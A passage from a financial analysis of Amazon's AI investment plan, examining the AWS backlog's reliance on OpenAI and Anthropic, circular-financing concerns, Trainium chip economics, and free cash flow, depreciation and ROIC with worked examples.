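On the October earnings call, Jassy described the backlog as diversified, and there is some support for this. Subtracting the two laboratories' known contracts leaves about $330 billion, compared with about $206 billion at the end of 2025 after subtracting OpenAI's original $38 billion. On these figures, other customers' commitments grew by 60 percent in nine months. Most of that growth came in the third quarter, though, so the estimate depends on how much of the $82 billion increase came from OpenAI. The backlog is also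 diversified only by the standards of the AI boom, since two young companies may account for two-fifths of it.

Amazon's competitors are in a similar position. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion combined backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle in the spring, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information. If either company ran short of money, its suppliers would all compete for its remaining money.

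### The circular-financing objection

Amazon is also a large investor in both laboratories. Critics of such deals call them circular financing, because some of the money may come back to the company that supplied it:

1. Amazon invests cash in an AI laboratory.
2. The laboratory commits to spending money at AWS.
3. AWS adds the commitment to its backlog, and counts the laboratory's spending as revenue when it delivers the computing.
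4. Amazon cites the backlog and revenue as evidence of demand, and builds more data centers.

In an extreme case, a company could give a customer $10 billion, get all of it back as sales and report rapid growth, even though nobody else had bought anything. The sales would be genuine under accounting rules but would provide no evidence of demand.

Amazon's deals have some of these features. In April it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic as part of the expanded agreement that brought AWS the ten-year commitment. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* calls the deal nearly identical to Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI deal two months earlier.

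Amazon bought $15 billion of OpenAI preferred stock in the first quarter and agreed to buy another $35 billion. It can buy the rest at any time, but must do so once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, subject to further conditions. The agreement ends if Amazon has not invested the $35 billion by the end of 2028, or earlier in some circumstances. The full $50 billion equals four years of average payments under OpenAI's new AWS contract.

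These terms protect Amazon as an investor more than they protect AWS as a supplier. If OpenAI misses its milestones and postpones its listing, Amazon can keep its $35 billion, but OpenAI would lose that funding when it most needed help to pay its AWS bills.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) breaks this down into $8 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) bought between 2023 and 2025, and two $5 billion purchases of preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic can draw up to another $15 billion from a financing facility. None of this money was available at first, and Amazon releases it as AWS delivers computing capacity. In return, Anthropic can issue Amazon new notes or, after a listing, common stock.

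The facility is the clearest example of circular financing in the two deals. When AWS delivers computing, Anthropic has to pay for it and also gains access to more of Amazon's cash. The remaining $15 billion would cover about 16 months of the average minimum. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the figures for how much capacity unlocks each part of the money. The contracts also cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12 percent.

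Circular financing can also inflate Amazon's free cash flow. A laboratory's payments to AWS add to Amazon's cash from operations, but Amazon's purchases of the laboratory's shares don't reduce free cash flow, which subtracts only spending on property and equipment. If Amazon invested $1 billion in a laboratory that spent it all at AWS, then before the cost of providing the service, Amazon's free cash flow would be $1 billion higher and its bank balance would be unchanged.

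Amazon also profits when the laboratories' valuations rise. In the first quarter of 2026, it recorded about $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains, mostly on its investment in Anthropic. These gains made up 42 percent of Amazon's pre-tax income. They don't count toward AWS's sales or operating income, so they can't explain AWS's growth, but they make Amazon's net income a poor guide to how well the data centers are doing.

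The objection applies to only part of the commitments. If Amazon invests everything it has promised, its investments will total $50 billion in OpenAI and $33 billion in Anthropic. The two companies have committed to spend $248 billion at AWS, so even if they spent all of Amazon's investment there, about two-thirds of the money would have to come from elsewhere. Amazon's money could still fund much of their AWS spending in the first few years, since $83 billion equals about three and a half years of their average new commitments.

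Amazon also receives Anthropic shares for its money, and so far they have been an excellent investment. At the end of March, its Anthropic holdings were worth about $74 billion on paper. That figure reflected a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic, which has since risen to $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). So Amazon had good reason to invest whether or not the money helped AWS, though the shares' value depends on the same AI boom as AWS's sales.

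### Whether the laboratories can pay

The best reply to the objection is that the laboratories have customers of their own. Ojha argues in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* that the arrangements would be more worrying if demand from those customers were less obvious. Anthropic's usage grew 80-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and it had to limit use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Usage alone is weak evidence, since a company can increase it by charging too little, but Anthropic's revenue has also grown quickly. It reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47 percent more than in the second and more than in the whole first half of the year.

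EconoTimes reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic therefore relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to sell its product as well as to run it. The revenue isn't circular, though, because the businesses that buy Claude through AWS or its competitors are spending their own money.

Anthropic can probably meet its commitments for the next year or two. According to Sean, it owed $69.8 billion under all its commitments in the 12 months after September, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion, enough to pay the whole amount twice without any revenue, as long as it had no other expenses. Amazon's $18 billion is a small part of what Anthropic has raised.

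But not all of the rest comes from independent investors. Google has agreed to provide funding that it can tie to Anthropic's revenue targets. Broadcom, which leases AI chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, at 9 percent interest in normal conditions. Anthropic will have to repay that debt on top of its AWS bills.

Anthropic's longer-term position is less secure. It has committed to $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure, about 13 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter pace. Its computing costs grew by 77 percent in that quarter, much faster than its revenue, and equaled 58 percent of that revenue. Anthropic can afford this if it keeps growing, but if its revenue stopped rising, the minimum payments would soon become a heavy burden because it can't reduce them to match lower demand.

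OpenAI is the greater risk to AWS. In the third quarter it had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

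OpenAI may still be growing despite two flat months. But if both of its AWS contracts run over the same eight years, they average about $17 billion a year, a third of its current annualized revenue, and AWS is only one of its suppliers. OpenAI's revenue doesn't currently cover its costs, so it needs much higher revenue, lower costs or continued support from investors to meet its commitments. Amazon's remaining $35 billion would cover less than ten months of OpenAI's losses at the third-quarter rate.

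A minimum-purchase term protects Amazon well against a customer that changes its mind, but poorly against one that runs out of money. If a laboratory couldn't pay, AWS would have a legal claim alongside many other creditors, but the two companies would more likely agree on a smaller commitment or a longer schedule. Amazon would have an extra reason to be lenient, because forcing a laboratory into bankruptcy could wipe out Amazon's shares in it.

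The damage would depend on why the lab was in trouble. If OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic while computing capacity was still scarce, AWS could rent much of OpenAI's capacity to Anthropic or someone else. A general fall in AI spending would be much worse, because both labs would struggle at once, other customers would need less computing, and Amazon's stakes in the labs would lose value.

According to Amazon's filing, the most it can lose on investments such as these is generally their current value plus any funding it still has to provide. At the end of March, Amazon had its Anthropic notes and its shares in private companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, on its books at about $90 billion, much of it paper gains. That limit excludes the data centers and chips that AWS is buying to serve the two companies. Amazon is paying cash for those, so losses on them would be harder to dismiss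 as paper losses.

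## What Amazon's own chips add to the argument

Jassy's third premise is that by designing its own chips, Amazon gets more computing from each dollar of capex and keeps more of each dollar its customers pay. Besides Trainium and Graviton, Amazon makes Nitro cards, which handle networking and security. AWS rents all three to customers through EC2, its cloud server service.

### Where the saving comes from

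Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips. Its gross margin is typically about 75 percent, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). If a cloud company pays Nvidia $40,000 for a chip, about $10,000 covers the cost of making it, and the rest goes toward Nvidia's engineers, software, sales staff and profit.

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, does the main design work for Trainium3. The contractor Alchip turns the design into a physical layout, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip. These companies also earn a profit, but Patel and colleagues write that Amazon bargains hard and leaves its design partners little profit. For most Trainium3 chips, Annapurna also buys the components itself, which avoids a markup from Alchip.

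Amazon still has to pay for the design. Companies generally record that cost as an expense in the year they do the work, so it lowers operating income and never appears in capex. Any figure for capex savings therefore overstates the total saving. The design cost is also roughly the same however many chips Amazon makes. If a generation cost a hypothetical $2 billion to develop, the design would add $20,000 per chip in a run of 100,000, but only about $1,400 per chip in a run of 1.4 million, the number of Trainium2 chips Amazon says it had received by February.

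Designing its own chips doesn't protect Amazon from the price of memory, which Jassy blamed for the $20 billion increase in the 2026 plan. Amazon buys the memory for its Trainium3 chips from outside suppliers, as Nvidia does for its chips.

### The $20 billion and the $50 billion

In the letter, Jassy puts the chip business's run rate at over $20 billion and says it would be about $50 billion if the unit were a separate company. The first figure is rental revenue, which SiliconANGLE describes as the run rate of the EC2 servers that use Amazon's chips. The second is an estimate of what Amazon would earn by selling all the chips it makes in 2026, mostly to AWS.

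A chipmaker records the full price when it sells a chip, but AWS collects rent over several years. If a chip would sell for $30,000 or rent for $10,000 a year, a chipmaker would report $30,000 in revenue in the first year and AWS would report $10,000. When the number of new chips is growing quickly, revenue from selling them can be far higher than revenue from renting out the same chips.

The $50 billion figure makes it easier to compare Amazon with Nvidia, but most of it would be Amazon paying itself, which cancels out in consolidated accounts. The figure also depends on the price Amazon assumes AWS would pay, which Jassy doesn't give. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) suggests that revenue could reach $100 billion by the time outside sales begin, but that estimate doubles the hypothetical $50 billion.

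The $20 billion is real revenue. In February, Amazon reported a run rate of over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, but the $20 billion figure from April also includes Nitro, so the business did not necessarily double in two months. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, writes that every EC2 server uses Nitro. Amazon must therefore be counting only part of those servers' revenue, and Jassy doesn't explain how it chooses that part. The $20 billion also can't be added to AWS's $15 billion of AI revenue, because both presumably include rent from Trainium.

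### How much Amazon could save

Jassy expects Amazon's Trainium chips to save "tens of billions" of dollars a year in capital spending "at scale". He also expects operating margins to be several percentage points higher than if Amazon used other companies' chips for inference.

The capex estimate depends heavily on how many Nvidia chips a Trainium chip can replace. TechSpot cites SemiAnalysis estimates of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 and about $53,000 for Nvidia's GB200. If one Trainium3 replaced one GB200, a million Trainium3s would save Amazon $28 billion to $33 billion. But Trainium3 is only about half as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra in a common type of AI arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*. If the GB200 is about as fast as Blackwell Ultra and does the work of two Trainium3s, the saving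 on a million Trainium3s falls to between $1.5 billion and $6.5 billion.

Neither calculation is precise. Raw speed is a poor guide to inference, which often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Slower chips also need more racks and networking gear for the same work. Still, the range suggests that Amazon will save tens of billions of dollars a year only if Trainium performs much better in practice than its raw speed implies, or if Amazon installs several million Trainium chips a year. AWS now installs about 2.25 million AI chips a year, including Nvidia's.

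Jassy's margin estimate is modest by comparison. Suppose Trainium saved $20 billion of capex every year. After several years, AWS's yearly depreciation would be about $20 billion lower. If AWS kept that whole saving, it would need $400 billion in yearly revenue for the saving to equal five percentage points of margin. That is more than twice its current run rate. Jassy must therefore expect AWS to become much larger, or to pass much of the saving on to customers through lower prices. He probably expects both, since he promises in the letter that customers will have lower costs and AWS will have better economics. On the October call, he said that customers had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using Amazon's chips.

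By Jassy's figures, Amazon's chips matter less to its margins than its data centers do. According to Millward, Jassy said in October that a cloud provider's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower when it relies on neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, than when it leases data centers long-term. AWS owns most of its capacity or leases it long-term, so it would keep that advantage even if it bought every chip from Nvidia.

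### What the price-performance figures mean

Price-performance is the amount of computing a dollar buys. For example, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a very large cloud company pays $1.17 an hour to own and run Nvidia's older H100 chip, and $2.31 for the newer GB300. The GB300 costs almost twice as much, so it has better price-performance on any task where it does more than twice as much work per hour.

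A chip's price-performance can be measured per dollar the customer spends or per dollar Amazon spends. Customers care about the rent AWS charges, while Amazon's margin depends on the gap between that rent and its own costs. AWS can improve price-performance for customers just by cutting the rent, which would lower its margin.

Jassy says that Trainium2 has about 30 percent better price-performance than comparable GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and that Trainium3 is 30 to 40 percent better than Trainium2. Together, these gains mean that a dollar spent on Trainium3 should buy 69 to 82 percent more computing than a dollar spent on the GPUs compared with Trainium2 (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 and 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82), so the same work would cost 41 to 45 percent less.

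Jassy doesn't name those GPUs, but they were probably from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, since Amazon announced its Trainium2 servers in December 2024. Nvidia's newer GB300 systems can have up to 35 times lower cost per token than Hopper on work such as AI coding, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA*.

Outside tests don't show the GB300 to be anywhere near 20 times better value than Trainium3, which is roughly what the two sets of figures would imply if they applied to the same work. The 35-fold figure is a maximum for tasks that suit the GB300 especially well, and Amazon's figure may be an average over very different tasks. Customers choosing a chip need a direct comparison between Trainium3 and the newest GPUs, which Jassy's letter doesn't provide.

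### The outside tests

SemiAnalysis published such a comparison in November, titled *AWS Challenger*. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real sessions with AI coding agents on Trainium3 and competing chips, then compared how much work each chip did per dollar of total cost of ownership, which includes running costs as well as the purchase price. At every response speed, Trainium3 beat every other chip they tested except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. Its main weakness was the wait before an answer began to appear.

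This is good evidence for Jassy's premise because it measures the owner's cost, which determines Amazon's margin. SemiAnalysis's *About InferenceX* describes the benchmark as independent and reproducible. Amazon's engineers helped validate the experiments, though testers often need a manufacturer's help with an unfamiliar chip. The result also depends on SemiAnalysis's estimate of what Trainium3 costs, and it covers only one kind of inference, so it doesn't show that Trainium3 is equally good value for training.

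Vera Rubin's lead matters for the 2026 plan because AWS will still be renting out this year's Trainium3 chips when its competitors have large numbers of Nvidia's newest chips. Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in 2027, and Dotson reports that it has already exceeded its performance goals. In December Amazon also introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps data in very fast built-in memory. Trainium3SR raised the peak output of Amazon's Ergo model from 400 to 2,200 tokens a second. Customers may pay extra for that speed, but these figures don't measure cost.

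Jassy expects Trainium to repeat the success of Graviton, which Amazon introduced in 2018, when nearly all cloud servers used Intel processors. He says Graviton now offers up to 40 percent better price-performance than Intel-type chips and that 98 percent of EC2's 1,000 largest customers use it. Trainium faces stronger competition, because Nvidia keeps releasing much better chips, whereas Patel and colleagues describe Intel as having grown complacent while its competitors raced ahead.

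### Who uses Trainium

Graviton has a wide range of users, but Trainium has depended heavily on Anthropic. Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that Project Rainier, a group of data centers AWS built for Anthropic, was driving most of the demand for Trainium2. Jassy cited the project as a "proof point" for Trainium, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*. Because Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, Anthropic's choice of Trainium is weaker evidence for the chip than the same choice by an unconnected customer.

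Trainium has gained other users in 2026. Converge Digest reports that OpenAI has committed to about 2 GW of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and that Uber uses both Trainium and Graviton. But Amazon is also a large investor in OpenAI, and Anthropic's agreement is much bigger, at up to 5 GW.

Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium. Its customers choose a model and a price, and AWS chooses the chip, so Amazon can benefit from a cheaper chip without persuading each customer to switch. Bedrock's use of Trainium shows that the chip works reliably on a large scale, but it doesn't show that customers would choose it themselves. Many of them are using Anthropic's models.

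Amazon still plans to deploy more than a million Nvidia GPUs, starting in 2026, so a large part of its AI spending will include Nvidia's margin. Trainium may reduce that margin, since a customer with a good alternative can bargain for a lower price.

### The cost of leaving Nvidia's software

Developers have spent years writing AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. A company that moves to Trainium may have to rewrite code, retrain staff and fix new errors, and a 30 percent saving on computing may not be worth the trouble. Anthropic could manage the move because its engineers write their own low-level instructions for Trainium, which most companies can't do.

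Amazon's TorchNeuron runs programs written in PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, on Trainium with few changes. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, tried it for a couple of weeks and found it "great", though they ran into several bugs and judged Amazon's software "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity. They also write that Trainium had been better suited to inference than to research, where engineers constantly try new model designs and need a wider range of software tools.

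TechSpot reports that Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, began moving a model to Trainium in March and had it running within a couple of months, with help from AI agents and a few Amazon employees. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia chips. AI agents are making it easier to switch chips, which helps Amazon win customers from Nvidia but will also help those customers move to Google's chips later.

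To remove the barrier, Amazon agreed to pay $7.5 billion for most of the technology and staff of Decart AI, which makes tools for running software on different chips. The price of a Trainium chip does not reflect this part of the cost of competing with Nvidia.

### Commitments and sales outside AWS

In October Jassy said that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton had each grown more than twentyfold in a year, as 鲍 and 陆 both reported, but he gave no dollar amounts. If Trainium commitments had been $5 billion a year earlier, Anthropic's $110 billion minimum alone would account for the increase, provided Amazon counts all of it as Trainium revenue. The increase therefore doesn't show that Trainium has become popular with many customers. Graviton's increase is more surprising because it already had many customers, but some of them may have signed long contracts because they feared a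 shortage.

Jassy also said short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than in the first half of the year. That is encouraging, though prices may fall when the shortage ends.

In April Jassy said it was "quite possible" that Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies, and by October Amazon planned to start selling them in late 2027. TechSpot reports that Amazon will begin with complete systems for customers' own data centers, that its engineers are testing Trainium with other companies' networking equipment, and that Graviton sales could follow. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) argue in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Nvidia and other chipmakers charge such large markups that Amazon has room to undercut them. Annapurna already operates separately from AWS, with its own profit-and-loss account.

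Selling Trainium chips to outside customers would bring in cash sooner than renting them out, and the customers would pay for the buildings and power. Outside sales could also spread the design cost over more chips. But Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, told Bloomberg that the main difficulty will be getting enough chips from TSMC. As long as supply is short, every chip Amazon sells is one that AWS can't rent out, and a competing cloud company could buy it and use it to take business from AWS.

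## Why cash flow falls first, and when the spending would pay

Cheaper chips reduce how much AWS has to spend, but AWS still has to wait for revenue from customers to recover that spending. Jassy's fourth premise rests on this delay. He argues that Amazon's free cash flow is falling because AWS is growing quickly, so the fall is a matter of timing, not a sign of bad investment.

In the letter Amazon published in April, Jassy writes that AWS pays for new capacity 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, depending on the component. Chips, servers and networking gear have useful lives of five to six years, and data centers 30 years or more. When capex grows much faster than revenue, he writes, payments for new capacity exceed the income from older capacity. Jassy expects lower free cash flow until the first batches of capacity are earning money and revenue growth overtakes capex growth.

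Free cash flow falls by the full price of a server when Amazon pays the supplier, while depreciation deducts that cost from profit over the server's useful life. Amazon could therefore report its highest operating margin ever, 13.9 percent, for the third quarter of 2026 alongside free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the previous twelve months.

### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $100 on a batch of computing capacity. Starting a year later, the batch brings in $25 a year for five years, after running costs. It returns $125 in total, a profit of $25. The table uses these invented numbers to show how growth affects cash flow, comparing a company that buys one such batch every year with one whose spending grows by 50 percent a year.

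| Year | Free cash flow, flat spending | Spending, growing 50% a year | Free cash flow, growing spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | –$100 | $100 | –$100 |
| 1 | –$75 | $150 | –$125 |
| 2 | –$50 | $225 | –$163 |
| 3 | –$25 | $338 | –$219 |
| 4 | $0 | $506 | –$303 |
| 5 | +$25 | $759 | –$430 |

Both companies buy equally profitable batches. With flat spending, free cash flow settles at $25 a year, because five older batches bring in $125 while the company spends $100. With 50 percent growth, free cash flow is about minus $57 for every $100 spent in year 5 and stays at that ratio as long as the growth continues.

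If spending grows at a steady yearly rate g, free cash flow for each $100 spent is:

25/(1+g) + 25/(1+g)² + 25/(1+g)³ + 25/(1+g)⁴ + 25/(1+g)⁵ – 100

This is zero when g is about 8 percent, which is also the batch's internal rate of return. The internal rate of return is the discount rate at which an investment's future income is worth what the investment cost, and finding it means solving the same equation. So under steady growth, free cash flow is negative whenever the growth rate of spending is higher than the rate of return on each batch. To have positive free cash flow while increasing spending by 50 percent a year, the company would need batches that return more than 50 percent a year, which very few investments do.

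Bad investments produce much the same picture. Here are three kinds of batch, all with spending growing by 50 percent a year:

| Yearly income per $100 batch | Profit over five years | Internal rate of return | Free cash flow per $100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 | –$5 | about –2% | –$67 |
| $25 | +$25 | about 8% | –$57 |
| $30 | +$50 | about 15% | –$48 |

Free cash flow is deeply negative in all three cases, including the one where every batch loses money. An outsider who doesn't know what each batch earns can't tell from cash flow which company is investing well. Jassy is therefore right that negative free cash flow doesn't show the plan to be a mistake, but it doesn't support the plan either.

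Cash flow becomes more informative when spending stops growing. If spending in the example levels off at $759 after year 5, the company with $25 batches has negative free cash flow for two more years, turns positive in the third and reaches $190 a year by year 10. The company with $19 batches never turns positive and settles at about minus $38 a year. Investors still have to check how much the company is spending, because even the $19 batches would produce positive cash flow for a few years if it stopped buying equipment altogether.

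Jassy says free cash flow and ROIC on these investments are "cumulatively quite attractive" a couple of years after they enter service. In the example, a batch that brings in $25 a year returns only half its $100 cost in two years and all of it in four. To return its full cost in two years, it would have to bring in $50 a year, a return of about 41 percent if it lasted five years. If Jassy means that AWS gets its money back that quickly, its investments are far better than the ones in the example. He may mean only that the yearly results look good by then, and he gives no figures.

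Delays also lower the return. If the income from a $25 batch starts after two years instead of one, the return falls from about 8 percent to just under 6 percent, even though customers eventually pay the same amount. Jassy's range of 6 to 24 months therefore covers investments with quite different returns.

### Depreciation and return on invested capital

Because free cash flow can't settle the matter during fast growth, ROIC is a better test of Jassy's promise. It depends on depreciation, and therefore on how long Amazon expects its equipment to last. The formulas are:

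Yearly depreciation = (cost – expected resale value) ÷ useful life

ROIC = operating income × (1 – tax rate) ÷ invested capital

The first formula is for straight-line depreciation, the method Amazon uses, which charges the same amount each year. Assume that a $100 batch has no resale value, brings in $25 a year and faces a tax rate of 20 percent, close to Amazon's in 2025. The assumed life changes the first year's results considerably:

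| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation | Operating profit after tax | ROIC in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $16.70 | $6.70 | 6.7% |
| 5 years | $20.00 | $4.00 | 4.0% |
| 3 years | $33.30 | –$6.70 | –6.7% |

The company collects the same $25 a year in all three cases. If it assumes three years but the chips work for five, it reports losses for three years and large profits for the next two, when it has no depreciation left to charge, but its total profit is the same. If the chips really stop earning after three years, the company has collected $75 on an investment of $100, and no accounting method can recover the missing $25. The chips would have to earn for four years just to return the original $100. So critics of Amazon's accounts are making a much more serious objection if they mean that the chips will stop earning early than if they mean that Amazon is reporting the costs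 late.

ROIC also tends to rise as equipment ages. With a five-year life, the batch starts its fifth year with a book value of $20, so the same $4 of profit is a 20 percent return. A fast-growing company has mostly new equipment, so its ROIC will look worse than that of a company that bought the same equipment more evenly over time.

Suppose $100 billion of Amazon's 2026 spending goes to chips, servers and networking gear. Depreciation on that equipment would be $20 billion a year over five years or $33.3 billion a year over three. The $13.3 billion difference, from one year's purchases alone, is about 19 percent of AWS's yearly operating income at its latest quarterly pace. If Amazon spent the same amount on servers every year, yearly depreciation would eventually equal yearly spending, whatever useful life it assumed. The assumed life affects profit most while spending is growing, as it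 is now.

Amazon's results don't include ROIC for AWS, but a rough estimate is possible. AWS earned $45.6 billion in operating income in 2025, or about $36.5 billion after 20 percent tax. Dividing that by the $190 billion of property and equipment AWS had at the end of the year gives a return of about 19 percent. The estimate leaves out leased assets, which raises it, but includes unfinished data centers, which lowers it. It also mostly reflects ordinary cloud services, so it is a weak guide to what AI chips will earn.

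The growth in AWS's profit gives a rough estimate of the return on its newer investments. According to Amazon's quarterly figures, AWS's operating income was $61.1 billion in the year to September 2026, up $17.3 billion from the previous year. After 20 percent tax, the increase is about 12 percent of the $115.9 billion that all of Amazon spent on capex in the year to September 2025. The true return on AWS's new capacity could be higher, because some of that money went to warehouses or replaced worn-out equipment. It could also be lower, because existing data centers may have produced part of the extra profit. Twelve percent would be a decent return, though below the 15 percent used earlier as an example of an attractive one.

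### How long chips and data centers last

According to its accounts for 2025, Amazon lengthened its estimate of its servers' useful life from five years to six at the start of 2024. A year later it shortened the estimate back to five years for some servers and networking gear, because technology was developing faster, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning." The shorter life added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025 and reduced net income by $1.0 billion, mostly at AWS.

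Amazon had expected the change to reduce 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion, according to *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* (Usvyatsky, 2025). The actual effect was presumably larger, because Amazon bought far more equipment that year than it had planned. Usvyatsky connects the change to the move from ordinary processors to GPUs and sees it as part of a wider industry shift.

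Clapham (2025) complains in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* that people talk much more about spending on AI chips and data centers than about the depreciation that follows. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry went further and accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming longer lives for computing equipment while Nvidia was releasing new chips every two to three years. Amazon is less exposed to this criticism than a company that has only lengthened its estimates, but it still assumes a life of at least five years.

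A chip can keep earning money after a better one appears, because many tasks don't need the fastest chip. The recent rise in prices for older Trainium chips supports the longer estimates, as do AWS's long AI contracts. But the chips AWS installs today have to keep earning money into the early 2030s, when the shortage may be over.

A shortage of power could shorten the chips' useful lives. If a data center has a fixed supply of electricity and a new chip does three times as much work with it, AWS may earn more by replacing an old chip that still works. A shortage of chips gives AWS a reason to keep old ones running. AWS currently faces both shortages, so today's prices for older chips are an uncertain guide to how long it will keep them.

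Jassy has also raised his estimate of how long data centers last, from "at least 15-20 years" in his previous letter to 30 years or more in the April letter. Neither he nor Amazon's accounts explain the change. The accounts allow up to 40 years for buildings, and the only recent changes they mention are to the lives of servers and of the heavy equipment that supports data center and warehouse infrastructure. Both of Jassy's figures are minimums, so they are compatible, and he may simply have chosen a less cautious one.

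In its accounts, Amazon assumes that heavy equipment lasts 10 to 13 years, up from 10 before 2025. If a data center stays open for 30 years, AWS will probably have to replace much of this equipment twice.

Long-lived buildings still help Jassy's case. Suppose $40 of each $100 in the worked example pays for a building and its equipment, and $60 pays for chips that last five years. When the chips wear out, the company spends only $60 to replace them. If customers keep paying $25 a year, the return over ten years is about 14 percent, compared with about 8 percent if everything the $100 bought is worthless after five years. The building may have another 20 years of use after those ten years.

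But if each set of chips lasts only three years, the company spends $220 over nine years and collects $225. It barely gets its money back, even though the building is full the whole time. The building's value therefore depends on how long the chips last and whether customers will pay as much for the second set as for the first.

### The first AWS expansion as a precedent

Jassy cites the first AWS expansion as evidence that the spending will eventually pay off. In 2014, during that expansion, a senior leader questioned the point of the business. Jassy writes that Amazon "liked the results", and AWS's operating income in 2025 was almost ten times its 2014 revenue. But he gives no figures for cash flow or return on invested capital during that expansion, so investors can't use it to predict how long the present one will take to pay off.

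The equipment was also different. AWS started with storage and general computing, and it could easily reassign an ordinary server from a start-up to a large company. AI chips are more specialized and cost far more than ordinary processors, so a larger share of today's spending probably goes to assets that AWS will have to replace within five or six years. Those assets have to recover their cost quickly. To earn an 8 percent return, a $100 asset that lasts 30 years needs to bring in about $9 a year, while one that lasts five years needs to bring in $25.

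Amazon also had a margin of safety in 2014 that it lacks now, because it depreciated its servers over only three years. Servers that outlasted that estimate kept earning money after Amazon had written off their cost. As servers proved more durable, Amazon lengthened the estimate in steps to six years. It now assumes five to six years from the start, so its AI chips would have to last unusually long to provide the same benefit.

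The chips' short lives do have one advantage, which is that if AWS buys too many, it can clear the surplus in about five years by not replacing them, whereas an unwanted building could stand half-empty for decades. The first expansion is therefore a better guide to the buildings, which AWS can fill with whatever equipment customers want next, than to the chips.

### The cash record so far

Free cash flow has fallen for two years, although the cash that Amazon generates from its operations has grown quickly.

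| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $115.9 billion | $77.7 billion | $38.2 billion |
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | –$42.4 billion |

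In the latest year, cash from operations rose 29 percent and net purchases 82 percent. This fits the pattern Jassy describes, in which the existing business does well while the cost of new capacity grows faster. If cash from operations had fallen, timing would be a much weaker explanation.

The yearly total understates how far cash flow has fallen in 2026 because it includes the last quarter of 2025, when holiday shopping helped Amazon generate about $16 billion of free cash flow. In the first nine months of 2026, free cash flow was about minus $58 billion. If cash from operations in the fourth quarter is also 29 percent higher than a year earlier, free cash flow for 2026 will be about minus $36 billion with capex of $220 billion, or about minus $64 billion if Amazon spends as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the third.

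AWS has remained very profitable as its spending has risen:

| Quarter | Amazon's net purchases | AWS operating income | AWS operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $38.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 35% |
| Q1 2026 | $43.2 billion | $14.2 billion | 38% |
| Q2 2026 | about $53 billion | $16.6 billion | 39% |
| Q3 2026 | $75.9 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |

The figure for second-quarter purchases is the yearly total minus the other three quarters. AWS's margin was 24 percent in early 2023, according to figures collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Part of the improvement since then comes from the longer useful life Amazon adopted for its servers in 2024.

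These margins will come under pressure as new data centers open. In 2025 Amazon recorded $65.8 billion of depreciation and similar charges, including charges for video content and leases, and bought $131.8 billion of property and equipment. Amazon has yet to deduct the cost of most of that equipment from its profits, and its spending in 2026 will add much more. AWS can keep its margin near 39 percent only if revenue from the new capacity grows as fast as the depreciation on it.

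Jassy doesn't say when free cash flow will turn positive, but the latest figures allow a rough estimate. In the year to September, capex was 125 percent of cash from operations. If cash from operations keeps growing by 29 percent a year, free cash flow will turn positive in two years with capex growth of 10 percent a year, and in four years with growth of 20 percent. It will stay negative if capex grows by 29 percent a year or more.

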